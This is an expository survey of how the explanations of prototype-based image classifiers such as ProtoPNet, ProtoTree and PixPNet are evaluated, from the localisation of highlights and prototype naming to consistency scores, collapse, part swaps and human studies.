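In an ordinary softmax network, a shift does not change the difference between two classes' weights on the same prototype. Stretching changes the size of these differences but not their signs or ratios. "Closeness to this prototype favours 7 over 9" is therefore a safer statement than "this prototype has a strongly negative weight for 7". If there are more prototypes than the latent space needs, even the safer statement can fail, because the network's behaviour then fixes only the score as a function of the image's position in that space.

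Several researchers have proposed reporting only what all good models have in common. Frénay, Hofmann and colleagues (2014), in *Valid Interpretation of Feature Relevance for Linear Data Mappings*, calculate the smallest and largest relevance that each input can have for a given linear mapping. They argue that this range, unlike the coefficients themselves, can be validly interpreted. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) keeps only those statements about the importance of inputs that hold in every good model. A statement is therefore excluded if it fails in even one good model, and there is no clear rule for how much worse a model may be and still count as good. The method also requires a computable set of models, which may not be feasible for whole neural networks.

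Donnelly and colleagues' ellipsoid makes it easy to test whether a weight in the last layer of a ProtoPNet has the same sign in every model in the set. The weight's possible values form an unbroken range. If that range excludes zero, the sign never changes and the prototype cannot be removed. Their removal check therefore also tests whether the sign of a weight can be trusted.

One prototype passed this test in a skin-lesion classifier with 21 prototypes. Donnelly and colleagues identified ten that either missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype. They removed nine, and test accuracy rose from 70.4 to 71.0 percent. The software reported that the tenth could not be removed, and when they forced its removal, accuracy fell to 57.9 percent. The data thus fixed the sign of its weight, even though this prototype seemed to have learned something irrelevant to the diagnosis.

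Even this result depended on which other prototypes were available. Donnelly and colleagues added 25 new prototypes, each a randomly chosen latent patch from a training image, and could then remove all ten of the original suspect prototypes along with nine of the new ones. The resulting 27-prototype model was exactly as accurate as the original.

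## Whether a high activation means a visible likeness

Even when the data determine the sign of a class weight, a user learns from it only which class's score rises when the prototype is active. The prototype's meaning also depends on what activates it. Users normally judge this by comparing the prototype's picture with the highlighted patch of an image, assuming that patches close together in latent space also look alike. Chen and colleagues supported that assumption by finding the patches nearest to several prototypes. Other researchers have tested it by altering images and recording how the activations change.

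### Photographs that look alike but match differently

Hoffmann and colleagues carried out the first direct test on ProtoPNet. They argue that its explanations make sense to a user only if two patches look similar to the network exactly when they look similar to a person. But the network may treat patches that look the same to people as different, or patches that look different to people as similar.

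To test for the first failure, they used JPEG compression, which shrinks image files by discarding detail that people barely notice. They chose 100 of the 200 bird species at random, compressed the photographs of those species to 20 percent quality, and trained ProtoPNet with three different encoders. Then they compared the activations for test photographs of those species with and without compression. In the examples they print, the similarity to the most active prototype drops sharply without compression, although a person can hardly tell the two versions apart. Different prototypes also become the most active, so removing the compression does not just lower every similarity in proportion.

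To address this, they trained new networks on photographs that each had a 50 percent chance of being compressed, regardless of species. The table shows accuracy on test photographs, first with photographs of the same 100 species compressed and then with none compressed.

| Encoder | Original training, 100 species compressed | Original training, none compressed | Remedy, 100 species compressed | Remedy, none compressed |
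|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% | 74.7% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% | 76.6% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% | 74.6% | 76.3% |

The photographs of the other 100 species were identical in both tests, so the entire drop in accuracy under the original training came from the species with compressed training images. Accuracy on those species must have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 percentage points. The networks had evidently learned to treat traces of compression as a sign of certain species, but the display showed users only bird parts.

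The remedy closed most of the gap, and accuracy was at most two points lower than in networks trained on uncompressed photographs. It made the similarities less erratic, but Hoffmann and colleagues say it did not remove the problem completely. They deliberately linked compression to species, so the experiment does not measure how often such a link occurs in real datasets. They note that one could arise when training images come from different sources.

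They also found the second failure. Changes too faint for a person to see could make a head prototype match a bird's stomach with high similarity. In 200 correctly classified photographs, these changes displaced at least one of the five most active prototypes 99.5 percent of the time with one encoder and 93.0 percent with another. Training the networks to resist such changes cut these rates to 34 and 27 percent, but accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 75.8 to 56.3 percent with the first encoder and from 79.6 to 58.8 percent with the second. *Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) reports a bird classifier that kept about 85 percent accuracy with prototypes drawn from photographs of cars.

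### Why the highlighted patch may be the wrong one

When a highlighted patch looks nothing like the prototype, the display may be misleading. ProtoPNet's software stretches the 7 by 7 grid of similarities over the photograph, so that each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, and draws a rectangle around the highest values. This assumes that each cell depends only on the pixels it covers. But each layer of the encoder combines neighbouring values from the layer below. If every layer combines 3 by 3 values, a value in the first layer depends on 3 by 3 pixels, a value in the second on 5 by 5, and a value in the third on 7 by 7. This region is called the receptive field, and it grows faster when layers also shrink the grid.

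In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) calculated how much of the image a cell of the final grid can depend on. In most of the encoders used for prototype networks, a cell can depend on every pixel. The lowest average they found was about 70 percent of the image, for VGG-19. They also point out that the class scores don't depend on a cell's position in the grid. Since only the largest similarity counts, swapping the grid's rows and columns would leave every class score unchanged but move the rectangle to a different part of the image.

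A receptive field contains every pixel that *can* affect a value, but many of them may hardly matter. Pixels outside the rectangle can still matter a good deal. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) showed in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* that changing only those pixels could weaken the activation or move the rectangle in four kinds of prototype network. They chose the changes for their effect, so the results show what is possible, not what is typical. To reduce this effect, they train the network to produce the same similarities when everything outside the highlighted region is hidden. This helped in all four networks but lengthened training by about 40 percent.

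*Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* measured how well the highlights pick out the pixels that the similarity depends on. For each match between a prototype and a test image, the experimenters ranked the pixels by importance and blacked out up to 2 percent of them, starting with the most important. They then recorded the average fraction of the similarity that remained, which is lower when the ranking is better. They compared the usual stretched grid with a random ranking and with relevance propagation, which traces an activation back through the layers and gives each pixel a share of it.

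| Network and images | Stretched grid | Relevance propagation | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, birds | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| ProtoTree, cars | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

All the networks in the table use a ResNet-50 encoder. For ProtoTree, the usual display was barely better than random. When relevance propagation was used to choose the pixels, blacking out less than 2 percent of a prototype's source image removed over 80 percent of the similarity in ProtoPNet. The same reduction in ProtoTree took about 7 percent. So these networks rely on a much smaller area than the receptive field allows, but the usual display often highlights the wrong part of the image.

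This affects any judgement people make from the pictures. In the usual display, 35.4 percent of ProtoTree's bird prototypes seem to show background instead of a bird, but only 0.5 percent do with relevance propagation. Someone auditing the network could reject a third of its prototypes because of a fault in the display. The difference was much smaller for ProtoPNet with the same encoder, 2.1 percent against 1.4 percent, probably because its photographs were cropped closely around the bird. Schlinge and colleagues chose relevance propagation for their evaluation partly because of these findings.

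### Making the network look only where it points

Carmichael and colleagues changed the network as well as the display. Their PixPNet takes its grid from an earlier layer of the encoder, where each cell depends on a smaller region of the image, and highlights exactly that region. To test the highlights, they started from an image of random pixels and restored the original pixels in order of importance until the similarity returned to its initial value. A better ranking requires fewer restored pixels.

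| Encoder | Average share of the image a cell depends on | Accuracy on birds | Pixels restored, PixPNet's map | Pixels restored, stretched grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, cut early | 9.7% | 75.3% | 13.0% | 84.1% |
| VGG-13, cut later | 33.5% | 78.1% | 29.5% | 99.2% |
| VGG-16, cut later | 52.5% | 79.8% | 32.0% | 55.5% |
| VGG-19, cut later | 70.4% | 80.1% | 43.4% | 92.9% |

Carmichael and colleagues describe PixPNet as the only network of its kind that truly localises to object parts. That description suits the first row, where 9.7 percent of a photograph is a square of about 70 by 70 pixels, roughly enough for a bird's head. In the last two rows, each cell depends on more than half of the image, and the highlight, though accurate, no longer picks out a part. Accuracy is almost five points lower in the first row than in the last.

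Newer prototype networks often use transformer encoders, in which every patch can draw on every other patch from the first layer on, so cutting the encoder early doesn't help. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) measured how much these networks depend on the rest of the image by encoding each highlighted region with all other patches removed. Accuracy on birds fell from 82.9 to 42.6 percent for a ProtoPNet with a transformer encoder, and from 82.5 to 0.7 percent for ProtoViT, a network designed for transformers. Part of this loss could come from giving the encoders inputs unlike those used in training, but after the last layers were retrained on isolated regions, the two networks still reached only 54.3 and 15.4 percent.

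They also did the reverse, painting over the highlighted region with the image's average colour. About 84 percent of the evidence that ProtoPNet attributed to the region remained. Most of the score for a highlighted beak would therefore remain without the beak, although a user who saw the highlight would naturally conclude that the score came from it.

Their own classifier encodes each part of the bird separately, so a part's score cannot depend on anything outside that part. It reaches 91.9 percent accuracy on birds, compared with 92.6 percent for the same design when all patches can exchange information. Accurate localisation therefore need not lower classification accuracy much, at least with a large pretrained encoder.

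### Colour, shape or texture

Even an accurate highlight doesn't show which feature of the patch the network responds to. If a prototype shows a white pelican's head and matches another pelican's head, the match could depend on the white feathers, the colour of the beak or its length. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Nauta, Jutte and colleagues, 2020) introduces a method for separating these possibilities.

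They make five altered copies of each image. One has shifted colours, one has paler colours and one has less contrast. In the fourth, a wave-like distortion bends the shapes, and in the fifth, a noise filter smooths away fine texture. For each copy, they compute

importance = similarity of the original patch − similarity of the same patch in the altered image

Suppose a patch has a similarity of 6.0 to a prototype, which falls to 3.5 when the colours shift and to 5.8 when the shapes bend. Colour then has an importance of 2.5 and shape 0.2, so this match depends mainly on colour. The importance of each characteristic to the prototype in general is its average importance over all training images, weighted by each image's original similarity. Without the weighting, the many images that lack the relevant part would pull every average towards zero.

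Nauta and colleagues applied this method to the 2,000 prototypes of a ProtoPNet that classified 78.3 percent of bird photographs correctly. The results often agreed with what a person would guess, as when colour mattered most for a yellow prototype. But shape mattered little for a prototype that shows red webbed feet, and its best matches in other species had red feet that were not webbed. Colour mattered little for another prototype that shows a red eye, and its best matches in other species had dark and light stripes around the eye. A user who named these prototypes "webbed feet" and "red eye" would be wrong about both, even if the pictures were faithful and the activations high.

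The same prototype can also match different images for different reasons. Nauta and colleagues show a prototype for which shape matters most on average, but some photographs match it because of their colour, texture or contrast. A single label may not fit such a prototype.

Nauta and colleagues adjusted the five alterations used to compute the importance scores so that each moves images equally far in latent space on average. This makes the scores comparable for a given prototype, but they cannot show whether the encoder as a whole is more sensitive to colour than to shape, because a feature to which it is less sensitive gets a stronger alteration. Smoothing texture can also blur shapes slightly. To show that the scores generalise, Nauta and colleagues compared those from training and test images. They report no significant difference, but the tiny p-values they give would normally indicate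 one. The best support for the method comes from the matching photographs, which anyone can inspect.

Five years later, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 papers on part-prototype networks in *This looks like what?* and still listed the meaning of the similarity score as an open problem. They ask whether it reflects colour or shape, or whether a user should ignore both. Some designers show several patches for each prototype, which narrows the possibilities, but the user must still guess what the patches share. LucidPPN separates colour from other features but doesn't distinguish shape from texture. Vision-language models can describe a prototype in words, but Elhadri and colleagues caution that the description reflects the features the language model detects, which may differ from those the classifier uses. They consider controlled alterations like those of Nauta and colleagues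 faithful to the classifier, because the answer comes from its own activations.

### When the most active prototypes do not settle the prediction

Even if every high activation reflected a likeness that people could see and name, the most active prototypes might not explain the prediction. In the invented penguin classifier of Soria and colleagues, the weights explain why the network classifies one image as a royal penguin and another as an emperor, although both have the same most active prototype.

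| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Activation, first image | Activation, second image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

Soria and colleagues call an explanation sufficient if every image that fits it gets the same class. A list of the most active prototypes gives their activations and implies that no unlisted prototype is more active than the last one listed. To check whether the list is sufficient, one can set the unlisted activations to the worst values for the predicted class within that limit and see whether that class is still predicted.

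For the first image, if the list has only the royal beak, the other four activations can be anything from 0 to 8. In the worst case, the crests are at 0 and the other three prototypes are at 8. The emperor then scores 80 + 80 + 56 = 216 and the royal penguin 40 + 80 = 120, so the list is not sufficient. Adding the second most active prototype, the emperor neck patch at 3, limits the remaining three to 3. In the worst case, the emperor now scores 30 + 30 + 21 = 81 and the royal penguin 15 + 80 = 95. The royal penguin scores higher whatever the remaining activations are, so these two prototypes form a sufficient set.

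The explanation is incomplete without the neck patch, even though the patch counts against the predicted class. The prediction depends on the royal beak being strong and the emperor features being weak, and a user who sees only the royal beak cannot know that the emperor features are weak.

In trained networks the sets are much larger, especially when the prediction is wrong. For car models, a sufficient set contains about 12 prototypes on average when the prediction is correct and 141 when it is wrong. For birds, the averages are 217 and 352. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of the usual ten-prototype explanations are misleading. That seems fair for birds, but many correctly classified car images could need ten or fewer prototypes, since their average is 12.

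The check is also stricter than necessary, because it allows combinations of activations that no image could produce. If a patch lies 1 unit from prototype A, and prototype B lies 5 units from A, the patch must be between 4 and 6 units from B. Soria and colleagues use this rule to build explanations from pairs, each giving the distance between one patch and one prototype. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, explaining a correct prediction took about 7 pairs on average, instead of a list of 37 prototypes. For bird images, the average was 671 pairs when the prediction was correct and 98,000 when it was wrong, which is every possible pair of the 49 patches and 2,000 prototypes.

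## Testing whether a prototype stands for a named part or concept

People or other software give prototypes labels such as "royal beak" or "red eye" by describing the images that activate them; the network itself does not name them. A label can name the wrong part, as when a prototype called "beak" responds to the tail, or the right part but the wrong feature, as when a prototype called "red beak" responds to the beak's shape.

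### How prototypes get their names

The simplest way to name a prototype is to look at the images that activate it most and describe what they share. Pathak and colleagues used experts' markings to label each mammogram prototype with the most common type of abnormality among the ten patches that activated it most. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) labels prototypes automatically.

Turbé and colleagues named the prototypes of their bird classifier, ProtoFM, by sampling images. For each of 77 prototypes, they drew 50 random images from those in which the prototype contributed to the prediction, and counted how many fell into the most common category. On average, 86 percent did, and 17 prototypes, including a "breast" prototype, reached 100 percent. A prototype labelled "human" reached 82 percent. Another responded to text in the photographs, such as a signature, which could be an unwanted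 bias.

Random images are a better basis for a name than the ten best matches, because they also show the prototype's weaker matches. Still, the 86 percent is probably somewhat too high, for two reasons. Each prototype's category was chosen to fit the same 50 images it was checked on, and a broad category such as "human" fits more images than a narrow one. Choosing the name from 25 images and checking it on the other 25 would remove the first problem.

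Choosing example patches because they look alike makes a prototype's name less reliable. *Prototypes of the Mind* (2026) includes this selection for coherence as an optional step. Suppose a prototype responds strongly to 100 patches, of which 60 show beaks and 40 show red berries. Ten random patches would include about four that show berries, so a careful observer would hesitate to name the prototype "beak". The ten patches that most resemble one another could easily all show beaks. The name "beak" would then fit all ten but be wrong for 40 of the 100 strong matches. An automatic labeller given the same ten patches would make the same mistake.

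### Consistency and stability

*Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, by Qihan Huang and colleagues, replaces inspection with two scores. Both need a dataset in which people have marked the positions of object parts, such as a bird's beak and wings.

For each test image of the prototype's own class, the procedure enlarges the grid of similarities to the size of the image, places a box of fixed size around the highest value, and lists the marked parts inside the box. If a(i) is the share of these images in which part i is inside the box, then

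consistency = the share of prototypes whose largest a(i) is at least μ

where μ is a threshold chosen in advance. To measure stability, the experimenters add noise to each image and list the parts in the box again:

stability = the average, over all prototypes, of the share of images in which the list stays the same

The noise is either random or designed to disturb the prototype's similarities as much as possible.

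Here is an invented prototype whose class has five test images.

| Test image | Parts in the box | Parts in the box after noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | beak, forehead | beak, forehead |
| 2 | beak | beak |
| 3 | beak, throat | throat |
| 4 | beak | beak |
| 5 | wing | wing |

The beak is in the box in four of the five images, so a(beak) is 0.8, and the forehead, throat and wing have 0.2 each. With a threshold of 0.8, the prototype counts as consistent. If the beak were in the box in only three images, the prototype would count as inconsistent, just like one that lands on a different part every time. The list of parts in the box stays the same in four images, so the prototype contributes a score of 0.8 to the stability average. The one failure is image 3, where the box may have moved by only a few pixels. Image 5 counts as a success for stability even though the prototype is on the wing.

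### Why a consistent prototype can still have the wrong name

Neither formula uses the prototype's name. Consistency uses the largest a(i), whichever part it belongs to, so a prototype called "beak" that always activates on the tail gets a perfect score. Checking a(beak) would easily catch this error, but the published score omits that information.

It is harder to check whether a prototype stands for a specific feature than whether it stands for a body part. If a prototype for cardinals always lands on the head, it may respond to the red crown, the shape of the crest or the dark feathers around the beak. The test images are all of cardinals, which usually have all three features, so they cannot show which one matters. To test "red crown", an experimenter would need the prototype's activations on other species with red crowns, and on birds with crests of other colours. The standard bird photograph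 dataset labels attributes as well as part positions, so this test would be possible, but the consistency and stability measures use only the positions.

The scores also don't account for how high the activation is. Every grid has a highest value, even if the prototype barely responds to the image, and a weak response on the beak counts as much as a strong one. The size of the box also affects the scores, because a box as large as the image would contain every visible part, and almost any prototype would then count as consistent and stable. The box comes from the enlarged grid, so it can miss the pixels that the similarity depends on.

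Some networks share prototypes between classes, so there is no single class on which to test them. Turbé and colleagues handle this by calculating consistency within each class and averaging the results. A shared prototype that lands on the beak in one species and the tail in another could then count as consistent in both, even though it merges two different things, as in the sun-or-dog example.

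The scores also don't depend on class weights. Huang and colleagues found that the last stage of ProtoPNet's training gives some prototypes a negative weight for their own class. Such a prototype could match the beak in every image and still make the classifier less likely to predict the species it belongs to.

### Current scores

In *OPAL*, Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026) compared seven networks on the bird photographs. They used published scores where these existed and tested their own network's stability with random noise.

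| Network | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPShare | 9.9 | 58.8 |
| ProtoTree | 16.4 | 23.2 |
| ProtoPNet | 28.3 | 56.7 |
| ProtoPool | 35.7 | 58.4 |
| PIP-Net | 49.8 | 89.7 |
| OPAL | 50.5 | 75.9 |
| LucidPPN | 71.2 | 66.3 |

Carretero and colleagues suggest that LucidPPN may lead in consistency partly because it was trained with masks of object parts generated by a separate model. Using these masks is reasonable if the aim is to have prototypes that match parts. But LucidPPN's score then measures how well it learned the parts it was given, while the other networks' scores measure whether their prototypes came to match parts without part masks.

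OPAL gives each class five prototypes, fixes their positions before training, and weights all five equally in the class score. In its results, about half of the prototypes land reliably on one part and half do not. Because the weights are equal, they cannot be used to tell which prototypes do.

Accuracy is a poor substitute for the consistency and stability scores. Huang and colleagues report that both scores rise with accuracy across networks. But Carretero and colleagues removed two mechanisms, one that makes prototypes compete for each location and one that ties each prototype to a single location, and accuracy fell only from 85.6 to 85.0 percent. Consistency fell from 50.5 to 40.3 and stability from 75.9 to 65.1.

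Scores from different papers are hard to compare. ProtoPNet's consistency is 28.3 in the table above but 56.0 in *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and Tomczyk and colleagues measured 2.5 for a version with a transformer encoder. Jia and colleagues' own network, AMP, scores 76.8, clearly better than their 56.0 for ProtoPNet, but this does not show that AMP's prototypes are more consistent than OPAL's or LucidPPN's.

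### Prototypes that collapse onto one region

A network can score 100 percent for consistency if all ten prototypes of every species land on the same patch of wing. Researchers call this prototype collapse. It makes explanations misleading in a different way, because a user who sees ten matches may think the network has found ten pieces of evidence.

Jia and colleagues attribute collapse to the classification loss. They argue that late in training, the loss shrinks the differences between latent patches of the same class until all of them approach the class average, so the best position is the same for every prototype of that class. To prevent this, they force the prototypes of a class to be perpendicular to one another in latent space. Without this constraint, AMP's consistency on birds fell from 76.8 to 65.0.

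Perpendicular prototypes can still peak at the same place, however. A patch with the coordinates (3, 3) has a large component in the direction (1, 0) and an equally large one in the direction (0, 1). Jia and colleagues therefore add a penalty for prototypes whose similarity maps overlap. Carretero and colleagues measured the problem in OPAL, whose prototypes are also perpendicular, though in a space that the network reaches through a further learned layer. Their measure is

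spatial collapse = 1 − (number of different locations − 1) / (number of prototypes − 1)

If five prototypes peak at two locations, the result is 1 − 1/4, or 75 percent. Without competition between prototypes for locations, OPAL averaged 77.3 percent on birds and between 72.1 and 93.6 percent across five datasets. With competition, it averaged 1.7 percent on birds and never more than 4.9 percent. So the constraint on directions did little to keep OPAL's prototypes apart in the image. The measure needs no part annotations, but it counts two neighbouring cells on the same wing as different locations.

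Lin and Wright (2026), in *Diverse by Design*, use annotated parts to detect collapse. They show a ProtoPNet class in which six of ten prototypes respond to nearly identical wing patterns, and another, the American goldfinch, in which five respond to the background. They assign a prototype to a part if its highlighted region covers more than 20 percent of the part, and then calculate two scores:

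coverage = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

diversity = 1 − (redundancy + imbalance) / 2

Precision is the share of prototypes that are assigned to at least one part, and recall is the share of parts that have at least one prototype. Redundancy is the overlap between the regions of prototypes assigned to the same part. Imbalance is the Gini coefficient of the number of prototypes per part, which is 0 if every part has the same number.

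For an invented class with ten prototypes and fifteen parts, the formulas give the following results.

| Where the ten prototypes respond | Coverage | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| All on the same patch of one part | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Each on a different part | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Each on the whole image | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The first two rows show that the scores detect collapse, but the third shows a flaw. A region that covers the whole image also covers every part, so ten prototypes that respond everywhere get perfect coverage. On both scores, they would beat every network that Lin and Wright tested. ProtoPNet has 0.443 for coverage and 0.152 for diversity, and the best overall result, from Lin and Wright's own network, is 0.596 and 0.427.

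The same flaw may lower the scores of precise highlights. PixPNet, whose highlights show only pixels that a prototype can depend on, has the highest diversity, 0.450, but the lowest coverage, 0.250. Its prototypes may miss the parts, or their regions may be too small to cover 20 percent of a part. Lin and Wright also trained their network with masks that separate the bird from the background. These masks raised its diversity from 0.277 to 0.427 but hardly changed its coverage.

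### Removing a part

The scores so far all measure where a prototype responds. To find out whether a part matters to the decision, an experimenter has to change the part and see whether the decision changes.

Contributions that add up exactly to the class score don't show that the prototypes are labeled correctly. Tomczyk and colleagues point out that the contributions add up this way in any linear head, meaning any last layer that computes a weighted sum. Suppose a class score of 4.0 consists of 2.0 for "beak", 1.5 for "wing" and 0.5 for "tail". If someone swaps the labels "beak" and "tail", the total is still 4.0. The swap changes only what we would predict about new images, such as how far the score will fall when the beak is removed.

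Tomczyk and colleagues tested such predictions on 200 bird photographs. For each part in a network's explanation, they compared the claimed contribution with the effect of removing that part from the image. They summarised the match with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Network | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| ProtoViT | 0.11 |
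| ProtoPFormer | 0.14 |
| ProtoPNet with a transformer encoder | 0.17 |
| PDiscoFormer | 0.34 |
| IsoPartFormer | 0.94 |

IsoPartFormer, the experimenters' own classifier, encodes each part of the bird separately. Its result follows partly from its design, because the test removes a part by leaving its patches out of the computation, and the network adds up terms computed from exactly those patches. When the experimenters painted over the pixels instead, the correlation was 0.90. With the same parts but an encoder that lets all patches exchange information, it was only 0.31. The low values for the other networks matter more for the meaning of prototypes, because they show that the size of a contribution in those networks is a poor indicator of how much the decision depends on the region the explanation highlights.

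IsoPartFormer's parts are image regions, not prototypes in the sense used so far. A grouping step, trained without part annotations, divides every bird into up to six regions that are meant to correspond across all images and species. Each species has one learned prototype for each region and one for each pair of regions. ProtoPNet searches the whole image for the patch that best matches a prototype, whereas IsoPartFormer compares a region's prototype only with that region. The removal test therefore shows that the credit given to a region comes from that region. It doesn't show that a name such as "beak" fits the region, or which feature of the region the prototype responds to.

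Class weights alone are an even poorer guide to the effect of removing a part, because several prototypes can respond to the same part. Suppose one prototype responds to the tail with a weight of 3, two respond to the beak with weights of 2 each, and all three have an activation of 1. The tail prototype has the largest weight, but hiding the tail lowers the class score by 3 points, while hiding the beak lowers it by 4. To predict the effect from the weights, a user would have to know which prototypes are active together.

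### Swapping a part

Removing a part leaves a hole, and a network may react to the hole instead of the missing part. Tomczyk and colleagues therefore also replaced a bird's wing or head with one from another species. They then checked which species the swapped part's own term favoured.

On six collections of closely related classes, such as bird species, car models and dog breeds, the swapped part's term favoured the original class in at most 0.5 percent of swaps and the donor's class in 57 to 80 percent. For birds, the figures were 0.3 and 66.7 percent. The scores from other parts changed by at most 0.044. On PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday objects, the swapped part's term still favoured the original class in 12.5 percent of swaps.

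The near-zero figures mainly confirm that the isolation works, since none of the original part remains to affect the term. The donor figures are more informative. In a third of the bird swaps, the term favoured neither the original species nor the donor's, so a single part often isn't enough to identify a species. The prediction for the whole image also stayed the same in 81.8 percent of bird swaps.

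Swaps can also show what would change a decision. Tomczyk and colleagues took 60 correctly classified birds and replaced parts with those of the species the classifier ranked second. Replacing a single part changed the prediction to that species in 14 percent of cases, but in 60 percent when the part covered the breast and belly. Removing a single part changed the prediction in only 2 percent of cases. Replacing parts one after another, in order of their contribution, changed the prediction for 97 percent of the birds, after 1.4 parts on average.

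In one example, giving a Brewer's blackbird the wing of a red-winged blackbird, a species with a red shoulder patch, changed the classifier's answer to that species. The swap changes the wing's shape and texture as well as its colour, so the red patch, though the obvious explanation, may not be the cause. Changing only the patch's colour would test whether "red shoulder" is the right name for the prototype.

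### Birds with known parts

Turbé and colleagues tested ProtoFM on FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds that avoids both holes and imprecise annotations. The birds have five kinds of part: beak, eye, foot, tail and wing. Besides consistency and stability, the researchers measured correctness (how faithfully an explanation reflects the network's behaviour) and target sensitivity (whether it picks out the parts that distinguish one class from another).

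| Network | Consistency | Stability | Correctness | Target sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| ST-ProtoPNet, a variant of ProtoPNet | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| ProtoViT | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| ProtoFM | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

A name such as "wing" would be safe for a PIP-Net prototype, even though the network scores zero for target sensitivity. ProtoViT's explanations do identify the parts that set a class apart, but its individual prototypes don't consistently match one part, so none of them should have a part name.

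This is possible because target sensitivity depends on the importance of each part, which combines the contributions of many prototypes. ProtoViT uses 504 prototypes on average for one of these birds. Even if each responds to several parts, their combined contributions can still indicate the right part. A good explanation of a decision therefore doesn't require prototypes with clear meanings.

ProtoViT's stability score of 0.98 is weak evidence that its prototypes stand for named parts. Stability measures whether a prototype stays in the same place in an image when noise is added, so a prototype can score well even if it lands on the beak in one image and the foot in the next.

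### What the evaluation frameworks would detect

Several frameworks combine such tests. Co-12, which Nauta and colleagues published in 2023, is a checklist of properties that good explanations should have, including correctness, completeness and compactness. The problems it can detect depend on which test someone chooses for each property. ProtoScore, which focuses on time series, builds on Co-12. Time series don't have parts such as beaks or wings, so checking a name such as "irregular heartbeat" would require recordings in which experts have marked the irregular beats.

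Schlinge and colleagues turned five Co-12 properties into 22 measures for part-prototype networks, 13 of them new. They applied the measures of prototype quality to the five most active prototypes in each image, because users see only a few of them. The measures cover the weights, the spread of a prototype's activations, its overlap with the object and the background, and its consistency across annotated parts.

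Suppose a prototype labeled "red beak" has a weight of 1 for "cardinal" and 0 for every other species. The table shows the results different checks would give if the label were wrong.

| Check | It responds to the tail | It responds to the dark feathers around the beak |
|---|---|---|
| Share of zero weights, ratio of negative to positive weights | No warning | No warning |
| Overlap with the background | No warning | No warning |
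| Consistency score | No warning | No warning |
| Most frequent part in the box | Tail | Probably the beak |
| Removing only the beak | Activation remains | Activation mostly remains |

The checks in the first three rows come from Schlinge and colleagues' evaluation, and none would detect a problem, because the weights are as sparse and positive as they could be and the prototype always lands on the same part of the bird. The fourth check needs no new experiment because it uses the part frequencies behind the consistency score, but it would miss the error about the feathers. Removing the beak would reveal both errors if the rest of the bird stayed the same, which is possible in a synthetic image.

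Schlinge and colleagues also measure how activations change when they alter an image's brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, add noise and blur, and compress the file. They treat a large change as a sign that the prototype represents low-level image characteristics instead of an object part. This is a reasonable test for a prototype called "wing", but one called "red beak" should be somewhat sensitive to hue. Because they apply all the alterations at once, their result doesn't separate the effect of hue from that of compression. Altering one characteristic at a time, as Nauta, Jutte and colleagues did, would show whether the colour in the name affects the prototype's activation.

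## Whether people read prototypes as the network uses them

A name such as "red beak" is a person's claim about a prototype. Part annotations can show that the prototype activates on beaks, but not what people who see its picture expect the network to respond to. Researchers have to test that with people. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (Nauta and Seifert, 2023) describes two such tests. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and predicts what the model will do with an altered input.

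### Accepting a prediction and rating a match

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran what they describe as the first human studies of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. They recruited 950 paid workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, 50 for each of 19 studies. Some studies tested heatmaps, which colour the important regions of an image, instead of prototypes. For one heatmap method, people's confidence in a prediction was almost unrelated to how well the heatmap matched the annotated object, so scoring heatmaps against annotations is a poor substitute for testing people.

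The prototype studies used bird photographs without species names, so participants had to rely on the explanations. In the agreement task, each person saw ten predictions, five right and five wrong, and judged from the explanation whether each was right. In the distinction task, people tried to pick the correct species out of four. For ProtoPNet, they compared the explanations for the four species. For ProtoTree, they judged whether the last two prototypes in the decision tree were present, and their answers led to one of the four species.

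| Result | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions that people accepted | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Wrong predictions that people accepted | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Correct species picked out of four | 54.5% | 33.8% |

Kim and colleagues report that participants' overall accuracy on the agreement task was 53.6 percent for ProtoTree, which is not significantly better than guessing (the table's figures imply 51.6 percent). Participants understood decision trees, since they answered 86.5 percent of questions correctly about a simple tree for classifying fruit. For ProtoPNet, their overall accuracy works out at about 60 percent. They also accepted 53.6 percent of its wrong predictions, but the match with the ProtoTree figure is a coincidence.

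Someone who saw exactly the same similarities as the network would score 50 percent on the agreement task, because they would find its wrong predictions as convincing as its right ones. A score near 50 percent therefore doesn't show that people misread the prototypes. The distinction task is a better test of whether people can follow the network, because it used only images the network had classified correctly. People followed ProtoPNet about half the time and ProtoTree only slightly more often than the 25 percent expected from guessing.

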